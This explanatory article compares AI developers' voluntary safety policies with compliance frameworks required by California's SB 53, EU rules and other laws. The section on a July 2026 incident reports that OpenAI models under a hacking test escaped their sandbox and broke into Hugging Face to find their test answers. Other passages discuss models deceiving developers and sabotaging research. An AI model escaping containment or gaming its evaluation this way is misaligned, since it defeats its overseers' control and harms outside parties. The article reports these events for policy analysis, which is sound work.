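# Separate compliance documents and voluntary safety policies at frontier AI developers

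## Voluntary safety policies and the laws that followed them

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish documents on how they guard against the worst harms those systems could cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These documents were voluntary at first. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, each wrote a second document for the law and kept the voluntary one. Google has a single document. When a company has two, breaking a promise in one can carry a legal penalty while breaking a similar promise in the other may carry none, and the two documents can look much alike to an unfamiliar reader.

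### What a safety policy does

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, describes such models as the most capable foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Progress has come mostly from spending more on training, so each year's frontier models tend to be those trained with the most computing power. Legislators therefore defined them by computing power. The act itself, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is rough. The committee warned that more efficient training could reduce the computing power needed for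 a dangerous model, and the European Union's default threshold for "systemic risk" is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

A voluntary safety policy is a developer's published policy on severe risks from frontier AI models. No law requires the developer to have or follow one. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its own policy, calls these conditional or "if-then" commitments. The company wrote its commitments before the risks existed because it expected new capabilities to appear quickly and wanted its staff to treat the safeguards as conditions of a launch.

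Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) includes a threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic's response is to maintain or improve on protections it first switched on in May 2025. Separate AI programs called classifiers screen users' prompts and the model's answers, with exemptions for some trusted users. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find them. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

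It is hard to test how much biological risk a model poses. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

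OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" ability in cybersecurity, the higher of two thresholds in its own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the policy as requiring safeguards before release at the lower threshold, "high", and during development at "critical". Both companies' policies left them to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether their own rules applied.

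### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and on 19 September of that year Anthropic (2023) announced the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy addressed large-scale devastation that a model causes directly, either because someone misuses it or because it acts on its own against its makers' intentions. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment later drew a lot of attention.

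OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework (PF), which OpenAI (2023) called "a living document". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top" in which rivals would adopt similar policies, and it thought the policies might become industry standards or inform legislation.

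Governments took up the practice that same month. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as well as the three companies that already had policies. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But the governments described all of these as "voluntary commitments", and a company could change its approach so long as it explained the change in public.

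Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve with a published policy. Some signatories missed the deadline. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories without a framework in March 2025, after the French summit, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices.

The twelve policies also differed a good deal. In METR's comparison, all twelve companies described safeguards for models in use, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The chip maker NVIDIA and the developer Cohere wrote about risks in particular domains instead of concentrating on catastrophes. Elon Musk's company xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others.

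These policies carried no written penalty for a breach, so the consequences depended on the company. The best-documented case is one that Anthropic reported itself. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps a list from October 2024 of occasions when it fell short of the letter of the RSP. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month interval ran out. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months in the new version of the policy released with the list. The disclosure was voluntary and fairly candid, but no public authority was responsible for checking Anthropic's judgment or its decision to extend the deadline.

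### California and the European Union

California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, went well beyond what the companies were doing. The 2024 bill would have created a state board for frontier models, required outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He then commissioned an expert report. SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, includes some of the report's recommendations.

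SB 53 is much narrower. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its approach "very light-touch". The bill set no particular safety standard and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. To meet opponents' objections, legislators had already removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

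In the act's opening findings, legislators credited the major developers with having made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". But they complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. METR's count gives some support to the charge of inconsistency. The committee's analysis gave another example: model cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. These vary so much in detail that a reader can get the false impression that one model is safer than another.

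California's SB 53 made safety policies compulsory for large frontier developers, defined as those whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable accountability. Other states' experience suggests why it took this form. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York's RAISE Act also grew out of the voluntary policies and requires safety frameworks.

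The European Union has a similar requirement under its AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A developer can sign a Code of Practice to show that it complies. The Code is more prescriptive than California's SB 53. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and must base its decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) presents this rule for decisions alongside the companies' own policies. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it approaches risk tiers and these decisions, and then to do what it described.

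As the deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller versions of their frameworks, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, assesses the companies' safety practices. It found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who makes the decisions. SB 53 requires neither numerical thresholds nor independent audits, so a developer could omit both and still comply with the California law.

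### One document or two

SB 53 does not specify whether the framework must be a new document. A developer that already had a safety policy could extend it to cover the topics in the statute and use it as its frontier AI framework, or it could write a second document for the law and leave the first unchanged.

Using the existing policy to comply with the law keeps everything in one document, but it also gives the wording of the whole policy legal weight, which the companies had not drafted it to carry. The basic terms differ too. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while SB 53 sets a threshold of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. A voluntary policy may also contain ambitions that a company is willing to publish but would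 rather not defend before a state attorney general. Writing a second document avoids that problem, but it leaves those ambitions in a text that the law does not directly enforce.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute depended on how to read a phrase in the PF. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI had placed the model in the PF's "high" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could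 not. It conceded that the PF's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The watchdog and Nolan's report both treated the PF as legally binding, but OpenAI did not say that it was in its quoted replies. OpenAI had introduced that version of the policy in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Less than a year later, people were arguing over whether, given the policy's wording, OpenAI had broken the law.

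In late 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) for SB 53 and other regulations. It stated that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, even where the RSP went beyond the rules or differed from them. OpenAI did the same on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF), which is both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the PF "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Google continued to use only the FSF. The Future of Life Institute dates version 3.0 of the FSF to 22 September 2025, a week before SB 53 became law.

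| Developer | Voluntary safety policy | First published | Major revisions | Separate compliance framework | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | 19 September 2023 | Version 2.0, 15 October 2024; version 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) | Late 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (PF) | 18 December 2023 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) | 28 May 2026 |
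| Google | Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) | May 2024 | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | None | – |

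## What the law makes binding

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. The developer therefore has a legal duty to keep the promises in that framework.

The section requires a company to write, publish, implement and comply with its framework. Without the last two requirements, a company could publish a framework and ignore it. "Implement" obliges the company to put its procedures into practice, and "comply with" makes a departure from them a breach of state law, even if no other law requires those procedures. For example, a company that promises in its framework to test its models every six months has to do so, although California has no general rule about how often to test a model.

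### The ten topics

The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. The company makes most of the important decisions on each topic itself.

| | Topic that the framework must cover | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices | Which standards to use and how closely to follow them |
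| 2 | Defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie, how to test for them and whether to have several tiers |
| 3 | Applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
| 4 | Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who makes the decision and what would stop a launch |
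| 5 | Using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of safeguards | Whom to bring in, when, and with how much access |
| 6 | Revisiting and updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures | What triggers an update and what counts as a substantial modification |
| 7 | Protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, by insiders or outsiders | How much security to have and which attackers to prepare for |
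| 8 | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to look for incidents and what staff do when they find one |
| 9 | Setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens | Which officers or committees are responsible |
| 10 | Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that circumvents oversight | How to monitor and restrict models that the public cannot use |

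Topics 4 and 10 extend the framework to models the company has not released. This matters because its staff may use a model long before customers can, and a model can cause harm from inside the company.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows all ten topics. According to the full act, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier AI framework consists of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Besides exceeding the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, the harm has to arise from a frontier model doing one of three things:

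- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act also excludes risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. A developer that foresaw no injuries and at most $300 million in damage from an unsupervised cyberattack by its model would have no catastrophic risk to address under the act.

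The duty also depends on the computing power and revenue thresholds that define a large frontier developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but legislators would have to make any changes.

### A duty that the company largely writes

SB 53 sets no number and names no safeguard for any of the ten topics, but it does set firm rules elsewhere. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material modification within 30 days. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Officials can check these deadlines directly,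 but they have to read a company's framework to find out what it must do about thresholds or safeguards.

A company's legal obligations can therefore depend on the verbs in its framework. To use two invented examples, "we may consult outside experts" leaves the company free not to consult them, while "we will not deploy above tier 2 without safeguard X" commits it to a specific limit.

If the company consulted no outside experts for a year, it would not violate its statement that it "may" consult them, because "may" permits consultation without requiring it. The Attorney General could not show a breach even with every email the company had ever sent.

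By contrast, the company would break its promise about safeguard X if its own tests put a model in tier 3 and it released the model without the safeguard. The Attorney General would have to prove the model's tier, the release and the missing safeguard, and test records, the release date and the system's settings could establish all three. The company would have broken its framework, and therefore the law, even if nobody was harmed.

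Even this promise has gaps. The rating comes from the company's own tests, and weak tests can leave a dangerous model in tier 2. The company might also have described safeguard X so loosely that almost any monitoring would qualify. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. If the framework uses the same definition, the company could let its own staff use a tier 3 model without safeguard X and still keep its promise. It would still have to describe how it reviews extensive internal use, but it could choose a more lenient rule for that.

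The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a condition of this kind, namely whether a "high" rating alone triggered extra safeguards. A company that states its conditions more precisely leaves less room for such a dispute and makes a breach easier to prove.

The main weakness of this approach is that it encourages companies to word their commitments vaguely. A company that makes firm promises takes on more legal risk than a rival that fills its framework with "may" and "where appropriate", even if the two run identical safety programmes.

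There are some limits on how vague a framework can be. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", so a framework that skipped one of the ten topics would itself be a violation. The Attorney General could argue that "we may consult outside experts" is too thin to describe how a company approaches the use of third parties. Courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help that argument. The act separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify how much detail a framework needs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

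The report also explains why legislators left so much to the companies. The companies have much of the technical expertise. AI also changes quickly, so early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves developers to design their own practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies claim. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of state laws, also supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

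The difficulty of predicting AI is a good reason to leave capability thresholds out of a statute, since a number chosen in 2025 might have been useless a year later. It is a weaker reason to leave out independent audits, because legislators don't need to predict the technology to require that someone outside the company check its records. SB 53 requires neither independent audits nor official approval of a framework, so it relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do.

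### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 shows how much can depend on the company's own text. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the open internet was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

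KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

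The act's exclusion for evaluations doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to report the attack. According to KQED, the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but the text is less clear. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Arguing that OpenAI had to report the attack would still be difficult, because it would require showing that the models had used deceptive techniques against the company and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

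A model's escape from its test environment comes within topic 10, so the separate framework duty required OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published less than two months earlier, to address such risks. But SB 53 does not require test environments to be sealed or monitored. Whether OpenAI breached the framework duty therefore depends on what it had promised about containment and monitoring, and how firmly it had promised it.

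In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Penalties in California

A large frontier developer can incur a civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to publish or submit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation.

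The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company runs a model for 30 days without a safeguard that its framework requires, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or thirty, with a maximum of $30 million. A single maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers, with revenue just above $500 million, and is negligible for the largest companies. The largest companies may well worry more about the cost of defending a public lawsuit and about having to hand over internal test records.

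Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and avoid false statements, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a user, rival or advocacy group that spots a broken promise has to persuade that office to act. By early December 2026, there was no public record of an action for this penalty. The Attorney General did sue OpenAI in November, but the title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law.

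### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice requires more detail than SB 53 but makes less of it public. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

A signatory must write a safety and security framework that sets and justifies its risk tiers and its criteria for acceptable risk. The framework must also outline the safeguards each tier requires, estimate when the signatory's models will reach the next tier, and explain who is responsible for managing the risks. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation.

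These rules would make it hard for a company to say only what it "may" do. It must link its tiers to safeguards, so it nearly has to say something like "we will not deploy above tier 2 without safeguard X". The company still chooses where tier 2 begins and what safeguard X is, but it must defend those choices to a regulator.

A signatory to the Code gives its full, unredacted framework to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, within five business days of finalising it. The Code calls for the company to publish a summarised version, but only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

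A developer can therefore have three documents: a voluntary safety policy, a published compliance framework, and a fuller European framework that only officials see. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its public summary for the Code, so a reader who finds a passage vague can't tell whether the version for the AI Office is equally vague.

California, by contrast, requires the company to publish the framework itself. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If the company broke a promise that appears only in the unpublished European document, enforcement would fall to the Commission, and California's Attorney General would probably have no claim under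 SB 53.

The AI Act's duties for these developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

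### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

The two laws differ more on oversight than on what a framework must contain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

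A framework written for California should therefore meet most of New York's requirements for the document, though a company would need to adjust its incident procedures. The company can't assume that compliance in one state counts in the other. SB 53 lets a developer substitute other rules only for incident reporting, and only if they are federal rules that California has approved. A company can still write one document for several laws, as Anthropic did.

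Illinois's legislature passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the act as modelled on the California and New York laws and as part of a push for states to build a national framework in the absence of federal rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 under Illinois's default rule for bills passed before June, unless its own text sets another date.

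The act requires large AI companies to have frameworks for reducing risk and to undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) specifies that these third-party audits must cover the companies' safety practices.

A California framework could supply much of the document that Illinois requires, but the company would still need an audit. The audit could also make a framework's wording matter sooner. Once a year, an auditor can check every release against a commitment such as "we will not deploy above tier 2 without safeguard X", without waiting for an attorney general to suspect a breach. An auditor can do little with "we may consult outside experts", except perhaps point out that it commits the company to nothing. The audits' usefulness will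 depend on how independent the auditors are and how much the companies let them see.

### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress could preempt all three state laws by passing a law that overrides state law on the same subject. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

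The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would preempt state laws that seek to govern frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Some other state laws, including those on child safety, would remain in force. The bill would require third-party evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and the evaluators would have to meet standards and be licensed.

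Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October 2026. It would preempt the same three state laws, and it too would require outside evaluators. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits". To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

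Hashim criticizes the draft but considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

Under either proposal, California could no longer require a developer to write a framework or penalise it for breaking one. Anthropic and OpenAI could then withdraw their compliance frameworks, rewrite them for the federal rules or keep them to meet European rules, which an American statute would not change. The voluntary policies would be unaffected, since no state law requires them. A federal law built on outside evaluation could be stronger than SB 53 if the evaluators had demanding standards to apply. Otherwise, it would replace companies' enforceable duty to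 keep their own promises with an assessment that might require little of them.

Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026. Its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

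## How Anthropic divides its commitments

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. Anthropic said the framework would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be.

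The FCF covers more kinds of risk than the RSP, so the RSP is not more demanding in every respect. The RSP goes further mainly in how Anthropic must assess, explain and justify the risks it takes.

Anthropic also said it wanted a law because companies couldn't quietly abandon compulsory safety practices as models became more capable or competition intensified. That protection applies to the FCF, but SB 53 does not directly enforce the RSP. Two months later, Anthropic openly rewrote the RSP and dropped its commitment to pause, partly because rivals might not pause too.

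### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how twelve developers revise their safety frameworks, traced the FCF through four versions. The latest is version 2, dated 24 July 2026. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, Anthropic lists the risks that the FCF covers:

- cyber offence, meaning the use of AI to attack computer systems;
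- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- sabotage and loss of control, where an AI system undermines its developer or escapes human direction;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each of these, Anthropic evaluates its models against a series of capability tiers. The FCF also explains how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

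The four categories match the four risks that every signatory to the EU Code of Practice must consider. METR (2025) used the same four in a model framework for the Code. Anthropic didn't name the Code when it referred to "other regulatory requirements", but the FCF's categories fit European rules better than Californian ones because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation. Anthropic's December announcement also left it out. The company introduced what it called "nascent" tiers for manipulation in March 2026.

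It is unclear whether SB 53 makes those tiers enforceable. A court could decide that they fall outside the act's definition of a frontier AI framework, which concerns only catastrophic risks, or it could hold Anthropic to the whole document in which it published them. The European Commission has a clearer basis for acting, because the Code explicitly covers manipulation.

Companies often describe their security practices in several places, and where a practice is described affects its legal status. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that two people must take part in controlling access to its models, that it validates each user's access, and that it uses multifactor authentication. In October 2024, it had also described plans to require several people's authorisation for access to weights and to grant that access only temporarily, but it called those descriptions "non-binding". If Anthropic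 commits to a control like this in the FCF, SB 53 obliges it to follow through. Making the same statement on a web page creates no such duty, although the statement must not be misleading.

In the FCF, Anthropic decides how its staff look for a critical safety incident and what they do first, but California's act requires the company to report one within 15 days, and the FCF can't extend that deadline.

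### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper from November, still cited that version. Anthropic logs changes on the policy's web page, where readers who need the exact wording can check for a newer version.

The policy has four main parts: recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and rules on governance. The recommendations come in a table that also summarises Anthropic's own plans. Its four rows, in shortened form, are:

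| Capability or use | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve on the protections it introduced in May 2025 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and share policy recommendations on the worst threats with policymakers | A similar argument that also covers well-funded groups |
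| Misaligned AI with wide access in high-stakes settings | Report on its systems' capabilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automating research and development (R&D) in key fields, including AI | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and improve its own attacks on its safeguards | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

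A misaligned AI pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic expects the risk from such systems to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe.

The recommendations are much more demanding than the plans. In the last row, for example, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to stop even its chief executive from misusing its models. It also recommends security that can withstand very capable attackers, roughly the fourth of the levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to explore "moonshot" research that might produce unprecedented security. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard at the time had to withstand, because it didn't think its models warranted that protection yet.

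Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the industry recommendations in the right-hand column, so quoting them as Anthropic's promises misreads the policy. It argues that the level of risk depends on what every developer does, and that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a real problem for any company acting alone.

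Some of the recommendations become commitments when Anthropic knows enough about its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

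These commitments are difficult to trigger. Anthropic itself judges whether one of the scenarios applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this does not oblige it to pause.

#### When a model is "highly capable"

A model is highly capable if it crosses the automated R&D threshold for AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also happens if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

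The second requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

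In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if the company estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that other factors might keep offsetting the help from AI, so the trend could continue. This test is sensible for runaway progress but less useful for judging how much a company depends on AI systems that do its research and might sabotage it, since that dependence can grow while overall progress stays flat.

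The definition also matters for the FCF, because tier 2 of its category for sabotage and loss of control concerns automated R&D. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised this tier on 24 July to align it with version 3.4 of the RSP, released 16 days earlier. So the compliance framework took part of its content from the voluntary policy.

#### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

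The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as public goals, "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its progress openly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching its moonshot research projects and finishing an internal report on whether changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects.

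Anthropic says it will try not to weaken the goals in its Roadmap simply because it can't meet them. If it misses one, it only has to report the miss. The Roadmap may still be useful if it makes teams compete less for resources and gives employees goals they can cite.

Anthropic makes firmer commitments about Risk Reports. It must publish one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. It must include an internal model if that model could pose risks from misalignment or automated R&D that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this applies to any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

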